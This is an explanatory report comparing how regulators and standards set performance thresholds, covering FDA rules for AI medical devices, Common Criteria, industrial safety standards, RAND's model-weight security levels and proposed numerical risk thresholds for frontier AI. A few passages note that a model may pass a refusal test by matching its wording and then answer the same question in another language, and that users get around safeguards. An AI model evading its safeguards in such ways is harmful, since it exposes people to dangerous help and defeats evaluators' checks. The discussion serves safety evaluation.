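Triage software for radiology, the category that would include the X-ray software, has a similar history. In February 2018 the FDA granted a De Novo request for Viz.AI's ContaCT, which looks for blocked arteries in brain scans and alerts a stroke specialist. The special controls require test results that demonstrate "effective triage" but don't define it with a number. The company's goal was 80% for both sensitivity and specificity. On 300 scans, ContaCT's sensitivity was 87.8% (81.2% to 92.5%) and its specificity was 89.6% (83.7% to 93.9%), so both intervals were above the goal. Many later triage products have used the same 80% goal.

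If the lower end of the interval had to meet that goal, the X-ray company would need to flag 172 of 200 urgent images, or 86%. With only 50 urgent images, it would need to flag 46, or 92%. Setting the goal for the lower end gives companies a reason to run larger trials.

The FDA sometimes writes a pass threshold into special controls. It tightened its rules for rapid influenza tests in 2017, after the tests had missed many infections in the 2009 pandemic. When compared with a molecular test, a rapid test must detect at least 80% of influenza A infections, and the lower end of the confidence interval must be at least 70%. The regulation makes clear which minimum applies to the estimate and which to the interval, while the IDx-DR documents are confusing on this point.

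| Source of the number | Example | Effect on a later company |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 80% for rapid influenza tests, with a lower end of 70% | Binding until the FDA changes the rule |
| Agreement with reviewers | 85% and 82.5% for IDx-DR | Not binding, but a starting point for its own talks |
| Precedent | 80% for triage software | Not binding, but it needs a good reason to fall short |

Influenza tests had a long record and an accepted reference test when the FDA set those limits, whereas IDx-DR was the first product of its kind. The FDA negotiated a goal for IDx-DR, so it could authorise the product without first setting a number for the whole industry. But outsiders learn about a negotiated goal only after the decision, and only if the company or the FDA publishes it. Requirements based on precedent are easier to find, though they can shift gradually as each product becomes the comparison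 for the next.

### Updating a model within agreed limits

A clearance covers the version that the FDA reviewed. The 2018 special controls for retinal software required a protocol describing the level of technical change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For IDx-DR, that level was the threshold for a new submission. In 2022 the company obtained clearance for version 2.3 by comparing it with the earlier version on data from the original trial, according to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*.

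A predetermined change control plan avoids the new submission. The company describes its intended updates in advance, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022 and allowed the FDA to require performance requirements for changes made under them. The FDA finalised its guidance for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

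- a description of the planned modifications
- a protocol for the data, retraining, testing and release of each update, with acceptance criteria set in advance
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes.

The X-ray company might plan to retrain its software on images from new scanners. Its protocol could require each update to reach 92% sensitivity and 90% specificity on images the developers have never seen. Only an update that met both thresholds could go to hospitals without another FDA review. The plan's thresholds apply to just one product, and the public may never see them.

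If the plan only required each version to be no more than one percentage point worse than the last, five updates could lower sensitivity from 92% to 87%. A fixed minimum prevents this. The law also requires a competitor to compare its device with the version that the FDA cleared before any changes under the plan, so updates don't change the precedent.

Many AI products still have no such plan. For example, the FDA cleared Overjet's imaging software without one in April 2026, according to the agency's public database.

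### Clinical evidence in the EU

The EU's medical device regulation requires clinical evidence but leaves the manufacturer to specify and justify how much is enough. For most diagnostic software, a notified body (a private organisation authorised to certify devices) then assesses that justification. Under EU guidance from 2020, the manufacturer must show that the software's output is linked to the medical condition, that the software processes its input accurately, and that the result is useful for the intended patients. The guidance sets no general minimum for sensitivity.

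An American company also chooses and defends its goals, but it negotiates with a single regulator, which publishes a summary of most decisions. In Europe, different notified bodies can assess competing products, perhaps with different expectations, and they generally don't publish comparable summaries.

EU law allows the Commission to set binding "common specifications", and it has done so for high-risk blood tests. A standard laboratory test that screens blood donations for HIV must have a specificity of at least 99.5%, measured on at least 5,000 donors. No similar specification exists for AI that reads medical images, although EU device law would allow the Commission to set one.

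The AI Act has its own version of the change control plan for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Changes that the provider set out at the first conformity assessment don't count as a substantial modification, so they don't require a new assessment. The Act leaves the provider to describe those changes and the resulting performance.

### Do cleared devices keep their performance?

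Researchers have checked only a small share of cleared products after release, with mixed results. Voter, Meram and colleagues (2021) ran a cleared triage tool for bleeding in the brain on 3,605 scans from their own hospital system. The tool's sensitivity was about 92%, close to the 94% reported at clearance.

The results for retinal software were much worse. Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021) tested seven algorithms, one of them FDA-approved, on images from nearly 24,000 American veterans. Sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86% and specificity from 60% to 84%. The study shows that trial results may reveal little about performance under other conditions. It doesn't show that an approved product got worse, because the researchers did not reveal which algorithm was which, and the images came from an existing screening programme rather than from the cameras and procedures of each product's own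 trial.

Recalls offer broader but cruder evidence. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found that 60 of 950 AI devices had been recalled, and that about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. A company can recall a product over a software fault unrelated to accuracy, and a gradual loss of sensitivity may never lead to a recall.

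Such a loss of performance may go unnoticed in an autonomous system. A radiologist reads every X-ray that triage software sorts, so a hospital can count the software's misses. When retinal software clears a patient, no specialist looks at the image, and a mistake may surface only at a later eye examination. Retinal software is also rarely used, which leaves little data to study. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues, who were writing about competitors, put the first two products' share of US screenings below 0.1%. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect changes over time.

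### Generative AI and answers that vary

Sensitivity and specificity require a yes-or-no answer that an expert can mark as right or wrong. Generative AI might instead draft a whole radiology report, and two good reports on the same X-ray can differ in wording, detail and emphasis.

FDA advisers discussed generative AI devices in November 2024 and their use in mental health in November 2025. On 18 August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked in a discussion paper how to assess the risks of generative AI devices, evaluate them before release and monitor them afterwards. It proposes judging a device's risk by how independently it acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports this approach in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) and asks the FDA to use it in deciding how much evidence to expect. A tool that explains test results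 to patients would then need different evidence from one that orders treatment.

The FDA received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Making developers responsible would settle who has to produce the evidence, but regulators would still need to decide what score is good enough.

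For an urgent finding such as a collapsed lung, an evaluator can check whether the draft report mentions it when it is present, and calculate sensitivity as for any other software. But a report could mention every urgent finding and also invent a tumour, or describe a real one so vaguely that the doctor ignores it. To catch such mistakes, experts would have to read the drafts and count the serious errors. A limit such as 2 serious errors per 100 reports would mean little until the experts agreed on what counts as serious. The software might also write a different report if given the same image again.

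## How do security and functional safety standards combine process and product requirements?

Security and functional safety standards combine requirements for the product with requirements for how the supplier develops it, and they grade products in levels. They do so because error rates are less useful in these fields than for diagnostic software, which regulators can judge by how often it errs on typical patients. A firewall's error rate on typical traffic is much less informative, because attackers search for the one message that gets through. A system that keeps a chemical plant from exploding should fail so rarely that its failure rate is hard to measure.

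### Common Criteria

Common Criteria, published as ISO/IEC 15408, is the main international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. Patel (2026), in *SoK*, describes the certification procedure from experience at an American testing laboratory. An accredited laboratory examines the product, and a national authority reviews the laboratory's work before the product gets its certificate. More than 30 countries belong to an arrangement for recognising these certificates.

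The requirements come in two kinds of document. A protection profile lists the requirements for a type of product, such as a firewall. The vendor writes a security target for a single product to identify the parts the laboratory will examine and state its claims about them, often by adopting a profile.

Both documents contain functional requirements, which specify what the product must do, and assurance requirements, which specify the evidence the vendor must supply and how the laboratory must check it. A functional requirement can be a performance requirement, such as rejecting a connection if the other side's credentials are invalid, or a design requirement, such as using a named encryption algorithm. Many assurance requirements are process requirements, such as tracking every version of the code.

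Common Criteria (2022) bundles assurance requirements into seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs). Each level includes nearly everything below it, often in a stricter form.

| Level | Main additions | Attacker assumed in penetration tests |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | The laboratory tests the product against its specification, checks the user guidance and searches for published flaws | Basic |
| EAL2 | The developer supplies design information and its own test results, and the laboratory looks for flaws in the design | Basic |
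| EAL3 | Fuller test coverage and controls on the development environment | Basic |
| EAL4 | More design detail, and the source code of the security functions | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | Semi-formal design descriptions and a better-structured architecture | Moderate |
| EAL6 | A mathematical model of selected security policies and a deeper search for flaws | High |
| EAL7 | Mathematical comparison of specification and design, and a complete check of the developer's tests | High |

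An Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) indicates how thoroughly the laboratory checked the vendor's claims, not how much the vendor claimed. Suppose one maker of X-ray software claims a sensitivity of 97% and an inspector only reads its test report, while another claims 80% and a laboratory repeats the test and examines the code. The second claim has higher assurance, but the first product may well be better. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) mentions a version of Windows with an EAL4 certificate that assumed well-managed users with no hostile intent. The certificate was of little use to anyone who connected the computer to the internet.

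The right-hand column of the table is a partial exception, because a product at EAL6 has withstood a more capable attacker than one at EAL2. But this result covers only the functions inside the boundary the vendor set for the evaluation.

### Certified products with serious flaws

An evaluation takes months or years and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits US agencies for Congress, criticised the American scheme for offering no evidence that certification improved security. Agencies often found that only older versions of a product were certified, according to Route Fifty's *GAO* (2006).

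Some certified products have also had embarrassing flaws. Researchers defeated a certified device for entering card PINs by cutting a small hole in its case and attaching a paperclip to an internal line. In 2017, other researchers showed how to work out secret keys on Infineon chips with high assurance levels, and Estonia had issued identity cards containing such chips. EUCLEAK, a flaw found later in Infineon's cryptographic library, went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that some products with German certificates needed new software and recertification.

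Janovsky and colleagues compared more than 5,300 certificates with the main US database of published vulnerabilities. Products with higher EALs tended to have less severe flaws, but not fewer (the rank correlation with severity was −0.28, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Requirements on how a developer manages versions and changes correlated with lower severity about as strongly (−0.35) as requirements on vulnerability testing (−0.34). This is weak evidence in favor of process requirements, because both kinds of requirements tend to get stricter together at higher EALs and their effects can't be separated using this data.

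The study also leaves out smartcards, whose makers rarely report flaws to that database. According to *Chain of trust* (2024), 97% of certified smartcards are at EAL4 or higher, so the correlations provide little evidence about the products that most often reach the top levels.

About 59% of the flaws became public after certification, when laboratories were no longer examining the product. A certificate covers one version in one configuration. If the vendor releases a security patch, a customer has to choose between the certified version, which has a known flaw, and a patched version that nobody has certified. Some vendors are also slow to fix flaws. One fixed three flaws three years after certification, although all three were public before the product was certified.

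### Two reforms

The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which runs the American scheme, stopped awarding EALs in the early 2010s. Its director, Janine Pedersen, said evaluations had become "much more of a paperwork exercise than actually testing the product", according to Federal News Network's *NSA revamps processes to more quickly approve commercial technology*. Two laboratories could also reach very different results on the same product, depending on what they chose to measure.

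NIAP now requires every product of a given type to match the same profile exactly. Government agencies, vendors, academics and laboratories write the profiles together (NIAP, 2023), and each profile comes with step-by-step tests. Patel gives the example of a vendor whose security target lists twelve encryption options. The evaluator tries to connect with each one and finds that the device supports only nine, exposing a false claim that a document review would miss.

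The reform made products comparable but gave up the option of evaluating them at different levels of depth. Evaluators under these profiles typically search public sources for known flaws and assume an attacker with basic skills and equipment, which is a weak test for a router that a foreign intelligence agency wants to break into.

The European Union kept graded levels. Its voluntary scheme, the EUCC, has applied since February 2025 and offers two, "substantial" and "high". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) bases the level on how demanding the vulnerability analysis was, which relates it more closely to the attackers a product can resist. The certification body must also check that the level suits the risk of the intended use. Vendors can't assess their own products, and certificates last at most five years.

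The EU scheme deals with ageing certificates through a process requirement. A certificate holder must have procedures for handling vulnerabilities, analyse any that it learns about and report those that attackers could exploit. According to *EUCC Certification Scheme*, from the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, the Commission amended the rules in December 2025, partly to address how certificates carry over when products change.

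### Attackers as a yardstick

IEC 62443 is a series of standards for the computers and networks that run factories, power stations and waterworks. It defines four security levels by the kind of attacker a system should withstand. The right-hand column shows how a login requirement becomes stricter with each level.

| Level | Attacker | Login requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone who causes harm by accident or out of casual curiosity | Users must log in |
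| 2 | A deliberate attacker with simple means, few resources and general skills | Each user has a separate identity |
| 3 | A deliberate attacker with sophisticated means, moderate resources and knowledge of control systems | A second proof of identity for logins from untrusted networks |
| 4 | The same, with extensive resources and strong motivation | A second proof of identity for all logins |

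The security level is defined by the kind of attacker the product is meant to resist, but the requirements for reaching it are largely design requirements. An assessor therefore checks mostly whether the product has the listed features. A product with all of them could still contain a programming error that lets a well-funded attacker in.

The series uses the same scale for three things. The target level is what the plant's owner decides the plant needs. The capability level is what a product can provide when configured properly. The achieved level is what the installed system provides. For example, a waterworks might need level 3 for its pumps and buy a controller capable of level 3, then let all its engineers share one password. Its achieved level for logins would be 1, but the controller's certificate would not show this because it covers only the controller's capability.

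Suppliers get a separate score for how they develop products, on a scale of four maturity levels:

1. The supplier works in an improvised way, with little documentation.
2. It has written procedures and can manage development by them.
3. It can show that its staff follow the procedures repeatedly.
4. It measures how well the procedures work and improves them.

A supplier with disciplined processes may sell a simple product that is only capable of security level 1. With separate scores for process and product, a buyer can see that the supplier is well organised but that its product would be a poor choice for a power station.

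### Failure rates for hardware, methods for software

IEC 61508 covers functional safety in general, and many industries base their own safety standards on it. A company estimates the risk without a protective system, compares that with a tolerable risk, and works out how reliable the system has to be. The answer is a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. For systems in continuous use, each level has a range of permitted failure rates:

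| Level | Dangerous hardware failures per hour | Code that tests should exercise |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Every function |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Every statement |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | Every branch |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | Every condition that can change a decision |

Suppose a light beam, a controller and a power switch stop a robot arm when a person walks up to it. Per 10 million hours of use, the beam fails dangerously 2 times, the controller 0.1 times and the switch 5 times. The system therefore fails dangerously 7.1 times, which falls within SIL 2. The manufacturer could install two beams and two switches, so that either one in each pair can stop the arm. If a tenth of failures disable both copies at once, and the small chance of two separate failures is ignored, the rate drops to 0.8 per 10 million hours. That rate meets SIL 3 for random failures.

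Failure rates can't be calculated this way for software, which has no parts that wear out. A program fails because someone made a mistake in designing it, and it fails every time the same conditions occur, so a second copy would fail at the same moment. IEC 61508 therefore lists development methods for software instead of setting a failure rate, with stricter recommendations at higher safety integrity levels. A developer who leaves out a "highly recommended" method has to justify the omission.

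In effect, hardware has to meet a performance requirement, and software has to meet mostly design requirements. Both also have to follow a documented safety process from the first analysis to decommissioning. The hardware and software requirements don't match very well. For hardware, each SIL is ten times stricter than the one below it, but testing every branch of a program, rather than every statement, doesn't necessarily make the program ten times safer.

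### Where a neural network fits

Suppose the robot's manufacturer replaces the light beams with a camera and a neural network that detects people. The network doesn't wear out, and it normally gives the same output for the same image. Its mistakes are design faults, so it belongs in the same category as software.

The prescribed methods suit neural networks badly, though. A typical network performs the same arithmetic on every image, so a single test image may exercise almost all of its code. The developer could therefore report nearly complete test coverage for a network that fails to recognise anyone. The network's behaviour depends on perhaps millions of numbers learned in training, and a reviewer can't trace each of them to a safety requirement as one might trace a line of ordinary code.

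Counting a network's mistakes, as engineers count hardware failures, works better in principle. But the error rate depends on the camera's images, and might be low at noon and much higher at dusk. By the rule of three, the manufacturer would also need 30 million hours without a dangerous failure to support SIL 3 with 95% confidence. A driverless fleet would need as many hours to show that it meets the EU's indicative limit on deaths. SIL 1, the lowest level, would take 300,000 hours, which a hundred cameras could collect in about four months. Direct statistical evidence may therefore be practical at that level, as long as conditions are representative and nobody retrains the network.

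ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI, in January 2024. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards can handle class I. They can't fully handle class II, but developers can identify other methods that give the system the necessary properties. No such methods are known for class III. The report also classifies how AI is used, from making decisions within a safety function to having no influence on one.

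The robot's camera network would be class II at best, and its use would be of the most demanding kind. The manufacturer could avoid much of the difficulty by keeping the light beams as the safety function and using the network only to slow the arm earlier. TR 5469 describes similar arrangements in which conventional components supervise AI or limit what it can do. It doesn't provide a failure rate for networks and, as a technical report, contains only guidance. A follow-up series, TS 22440, is meant to add requirements.

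### Security levels for model weights

Attacker-based security levels already exist for AI. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research institute RAND, proposes five security levels (SL) for protecting them.

| Level | Attacker that security should withstand | Approximate effort |
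|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

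These descriptions are much more concrete than "sophisticated means". RAND also recommended security measures for each level, but presented them as preliminary. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) want standards to specify what levels 3 to 5 require and how organisations can verify them. They prefer measurable properties, such as how quickly monitoring detects an intrusion and how often it raises a false alarm, to a vague duty to "adequately protect" weights. Some of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments and could profit from such standards, as the paper discloses.

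Verifying the upper levels would be hard. An assessor could hire one professional for several weeks to test a claim of SL2. Nobody is likely to spend $10 million and a year testing a claim of SL4, so the assessor would have to rely on checking features and attacking parts of the system. The level a system meets can also fall as attackers get better tools. If AI lets one person do work that used to take ten, defences that once met SL3 may meet only SL2, even though the developer has changed nothing.

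RAND's scale covers theft of model weights, so a developer could meet SL5 even if its model gives dangerous advice to anyone who asks. A standard could tie security levels to the capability thresholds that some developers use, so that more capable models need stronger protection.

### What else AI standards could borrow

Graded assurance would define levels of evidence between declaring a result and proving it. A standard for X-ray software could offer, for example, one grade if the provider ran the test, a higher one if a laboratory repeated it on images the provider had never seen, and a third if the laboratory also examined the training data and monitored results in hospitals. The pass threshold would be set separately, so a committee could require 95% sensitivity from every product and stronger evidence where the software works without a radiologist.

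Separate scores for supplier and product are probably the easiest part for AI standards to copy. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate already covers the organisation, so an AI standard would only have to add a score for the product.

Profiles for each product type fit the layered scheme of horizontal and sector standards, and the American communities show that governments and vendors can write them together. Patel doubts that this approach would work for machine learning. A profile works because an evaluator can check its requirements one by one, but a model's behaviour is a learned function, and it is unclear what a functional requirement for a classifier should specify.

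That seems too pessimistic for narrow products. A profile for X-ray software could require a minimum sensitivity and specificity on a specified set of images, as American regulators already agree on such goals with manufacturers. Patel's doubt is more convincing for failures that people discover rather than specify in advance, such as misreading an image altered to deceive the software. It also applies to updates, because each retraining produces a new version.

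### No specification of correct behaviour

All three standards rely on a description of what the product should do, which general-purpose models lack. A firewall should block certain traffic, and a robot should stop when a person comes near. A general-purpose model should give "good" answers to almost any question, but people disagree about which answers are good. Without a description of what the model should do, an evaluator can't tell a fault from an unwelcome but correct answer.

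A developer could write a security target for a few behaviours that are easier to define, such as a claim that the model never gives working instructions for a listed poison. Even that claim is hard to test. According to Patel, security evaluators check that a device refuses a bad connection for the right reason, because a device that refuses by accident may accept the next one. A model might refuse a question about the poison because the wording matches the test, and then answer the same question in another language.

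A narrow target would also leave most of what the model does outside the boundary. The developer could choose a boundary that is easy to defend, or assume that users won't try to get around the safeguards, just as Windows was certified on the assumption that nobody using the computer was hostile. The certificate would be accurate, but most customers would never read the assumption.

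## What numerical thresholds have been proposed for frontier AI standards?

Proposed numerical thresholds for frontier models apply to the harm a model might cause or to its dangerous capabilities, not to the quality of its answers. Researchers have suggested setting thresholds at a given yearly chance of disaster, a model's first success in a simulated cyberattack, and a fivefold acceleration of AI progress. Neither the EU's code of practice nor California's frontier AI law sets any of these as a common threshold.

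### Capability as a stand-in for risk

Most developers use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for example, rates a model "High" in cybersecurity if it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish. OpenAI may release such a model after adding safeguards. A risk threshold instead limits the likelihood and severity of harm.

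Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that capability is much easier to check than risk. A developer can test what its model can do. The risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how skilled they are and how well society has prepared. (Training compute is easier still to measure, but they would use it only as a first filter.)

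A capability threshold chosen without a risk estimate may be too strict or too lax. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly considered whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, not how likely that was. They propose that a developer first set a limit on risk, then identify how a capability could lead to harm and estimate the capability level at which the risk would exceed that limit. For example, the limit might be a 1% chance per year of a major cyberattack. If experts put that chance at 0.2% for a model that solves 40% of a set of hacking exercises, and at 3% for one that solves 60%, the capability threshold should fall between those two scores.

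The developer would then base its decisions mainly on the test scores. Koessler and colleagues consider risk estimates too unreliable to be the only basis for a release decision, but crossing a risk threshold could require a company to run more tests or notify a regulator.

A limit on risk also needs a scope. The US regulator of rocket launches once had a limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards: debris, toxic gas and blast. It replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million, close to the previous total of 90. For AI, the 1% could apply to each model, each company or the whole industry, and a limit for each company would allow a much higher total risk than one for the whole industry.

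### Pairing test scores with safeguards

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) turns a limit on risk into pairs of numbers. Each pair has a key risk indicator, usually a test score, and a key control indicator, which measures the strength of the safeguards. The paper's fictional example limits the risk of economic damage above $500 million to 1% per year. If a model solves 60% of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, its developer must protect the weights to RAND's security level 3, which should withstand criminal groups and insiders.

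The 60% score is a trigger threshold. Level 3 is a pass threshold that applies only after the trigger is reached, and a developer that can't meet it must pause development. Any two of the score, the safeguard level and the risk limit determine the third, so a stricter risk limit would require stronger safeguards at the same score.

Level 3 covers only theft of the weights, so Campos and colleagues would add indicators for how the model is used, such as how many times a month users get around its safeguards. The example soon became outdated, because by mid-2026 the best models solved about 93% of Cybench, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026).

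The hardest part of setting a threshold is linking a test score to real-world damage. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts which tasks a model would have to master to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by ten percentage points. They concede that such links are still hard to establish.

### A cyber threshold calculated from expected damage

Anterola and colleagues tried to calculate such a link for hacking. They wanted a common minimum for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose thresholds differ in kind. OpenAI's describes what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected annual damage gives both a common unit. For each type of attack,

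extra damage = extra attacks × share that succeed × damage per success

The table applies this to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, assuming anyone could use the model through a public interface.

| Type of attack | Extra attacks a year | Share that succeed | Damage per success | Extra damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing to take over accounts | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
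| Common malware | 3 million | 12% | $20,000 | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 300,000 | 20% | $250,000 | $15 billion |
| Ransomware, smaller firms | 50,000 | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware, large firms | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
| Data theft, large firms | 2,500 | 60% | $4 million | $6 billion |
| Four kinds of elite attack | about 160 | 1% or less | $50 million to $10 billion | $0.25 billion |
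| Total | | | | $67.9 billion |

The 60% comes from tests by the UK AI Security Institute, in which the model completed 6 of 10 attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Most of the other figures are assumptions. The researchers chose the starting values so that cybercrime without AI would add up to a published estimate of $500 billion a year.

The proposed limit of $1 billion comes from the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53. To meet it, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% (1/67.9) of what public access allows. But the published estimate of cybercrime damage has a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the estimated extra damage rises or falls with that figure.

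| Cybercrime without AI, per year | Extra damage with public access | Exposure allowed under a $1 billion limit |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $13.6 billion | 7.4% |
| $500 billion | $67.9 billion | 1.5% |
| $1,000 billion | $135.8 billion | 0.7% |

A tenfold change in this input moves the threshold tenfold. Safeguards would have to block about 93% of the exposure in the first row and more than 99% in the last. Public access exceeds the limit in all three rows, so that result doesn't depend on the estimate of cybercrime. The result for restricted access is much less certain. Anterola and colleagues assume that vetting customers would reduce the extra damage to $0.32 billion, which is within the limit. If vetting let through ten times as much damage as they assumed, the total would be $3.2 billion and the model would exceed the limit.

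Other assumptions could move the total in either direction. The table counts only extra attacks. If AI also raised the success rate of the 50,000 existing ransomware attacks on large firms from 50% to 60%, that would add $20 billion. The researchers also leave out AI's benefits to defenders, which could lower the total. Their second estimate of the success rate for large-firm ransomware, built up from the stages of an attack, is 8.4% instead of 60%, which would cut that row from $12 billion to $1.7 billion. The limit is only loosely comparable to the total, because SB 53 refers to a single incident and the table adds up a year of mostly small crimes.

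Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum that doesn't depend on these sums. Its lowest trigger is one complete run of the simulated attack within a limit of 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes). No model released before 2026 had done this. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and OpenAI classified it as High and added safeguards. Mythos Preview did better, but Anthropic's policy had no hacking threshold. The common minimum would have applied to both models.

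To prevent one lucky run from crossing the threshold, Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. This doesn't help, because with the interval they chose, the lower end is above zero after any success, even 1 in 1,000 attempts. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would cross the threshold 40% of the time in 10 attempts and 92% of the time in 50. A standard would therefore have to fix the number of attempts, which Anterola and colleagues say testers should set in advance.

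### Biological weapons

For biological weapons, the same method produced no usable threshold. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and multiply the chances of success at each stage. AI now helps a lot with planning, but that alone may change little. If attackers already get through a stage 80% of the time, perfect help raises their overall chance of success by only a quarter, whereas raising the success rate of a physical stage from 1% to 2% doubles that chance.

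Nobody has good figures for the physical stages of a biological attack, because sophisticated attacks have almost never happened. Anthropic has measured how much its models help people write laboratory protocols. It found a 1.82-fold improvement with one model and a 1.97-fold improvement with a later one, just short of its warning level of 2. But the samples were small, and Anthropic judged the next model slightly less helpful.

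Anterola and colleagues describe a possible future threshold. Experts would estimate how much a model would help attackers at each stage of an attack, and a computer would simulate many combinations of their estimates. The threshold might be a doubling of the attackers' chance of success at the 90th percentile of the simulations, with the improvement concentrated in the difficult stages.

### The speed of AI progress

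Automated AI research has no single route to harm, so Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold based on speed, which is met when progress is at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months. They derived it from wording used by OpenAI, which refers to progress at five times the 2024 pace for "several months", and Anthropic, which refers to a doubled pace measured over a year. If "several months" is taken as three, both amount to one extra year of progress, since (5 − 1) × ¼ year = (2 − 1) × 1 year = 1 year.

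The Epoch Capabilities Index measures progress by combining many benchmarks into one score. Between two earlier Anthropic models, the score rose from 122 to 138 in 357 days, or 16.4 points a year. It later rose from 145 to 161 in the 134 days before Mythos Preview, or 43.6 points a year. The second rate is 2.7 times the first, well short of five times.

This minimum is very permissive because progress at four times the trend could continue for years without crossing it. The same progress would meet Anthropic's wording within months. Mythos Preview's figure of 2.7 already exceeded a doubling over that period, but Anthropic's threshold also requires that automated research could plausibly have caused the doubling.

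The measure also captures only the progress that led to a model, which happened before that model could speed up any research. It doesn't distinguish acceleration caused by AI from acceleration caused by extra hardware, though Anterola and colleagues argue that much faster progress would justify more safeguards in either case.

### Probabilities that change with the evidence

A fixed threshold can class one model as safe and another as dangerous when their scores barely differ. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) criticise company thresholds for this and for using undefined words such as "meaningful". They also object that many companies compare a new model with existing AI rather than with a world without AI, which can make each small increase in risk look acceptable.

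One proposal uses Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked variables with a probability for each possible state. When new evidence arrives about one variable, the network recalculates the others. Suppose experts think there is a 30% chance that a model can write phishing messages as well as a professional. If phishing succeeds 6% of the time when the model has this skill and 2% when it doesn't, the expected success rate is 3.2%. A test then indicates that the model has the skill. If the test gives that result for 80% of models with the skill and 10% of those without it, the chance that the model has the skill rises to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.07), or 77%, and the expected success rate rises to 5.1%.

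A full network would also include attackers' resources, defences and the damage per attack. A regulator could then set a limit on the final probability. The network would show which assumption matters most, and expert opinion could fill gaps in the records. But an auditor would have to examine every assumption, and someone would have to keep the data and structure up to date. Jackson and colleagues propose no limit because they consider deciding when a risk becomes intolerable a "societal, not statistical, challenge".

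### How company frameworks score

Very few companies have set numerical limits. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. One researcher first scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, and others then checked the scores for consistency. Overall scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

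| What a framework should contain | Result |
|---|---|
| A limit on risk that combines severity and probability | No company above 10% |
| Numerical capability thresholds | 8 of 12 companies at 10% or below |
| Numerical targets for safeguards against misuse | No company above 10% |
| Reasons to believe that the safeguards keep risk within the limit | No company above 50% |

Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from the scheme of Campos and colleagues, and Campos also co-authored the grading. A low overall score therefore partly means that a company manages risk differently from that scheme. They also read only the frameworks, so they would have missed any limits that a company keeps private. The findings on numbers are more reliable than the overall scores because a reader can check whether a framework contains a number.

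A risk threshold combines a severity of harm with an acceptable likelihood, and most of the few numbers proposed cover only one of these. xAI defines a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage but doesn't specify an acceptable likelihood. Magic, a smaller developer, has a threshold for models that make certain attacks ten times cheaper. OpenAI once proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled the productivity of people carrying out cyber operations, but later dropped that figure.

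Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, after the grading. The old version had announced a threshold for cyberattacks without defining it, and the new one dropped that category. By April, the policy required a "compelling argument" that a model doesn't significantly raise the risk of chemical or biological catastrophe, but it didn't specify in advance which test results would count. It kept a numerical threshold for AI research, the doubled pace of progress.

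### What existing rules ask for

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models leaves the companies that sign it to define their own risk tiers and acceptance criteria, and to decide whether the risks are acceptable. By default, they must assess four kinds of risk: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also estimate when their models might exceed the highest tiers, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*.

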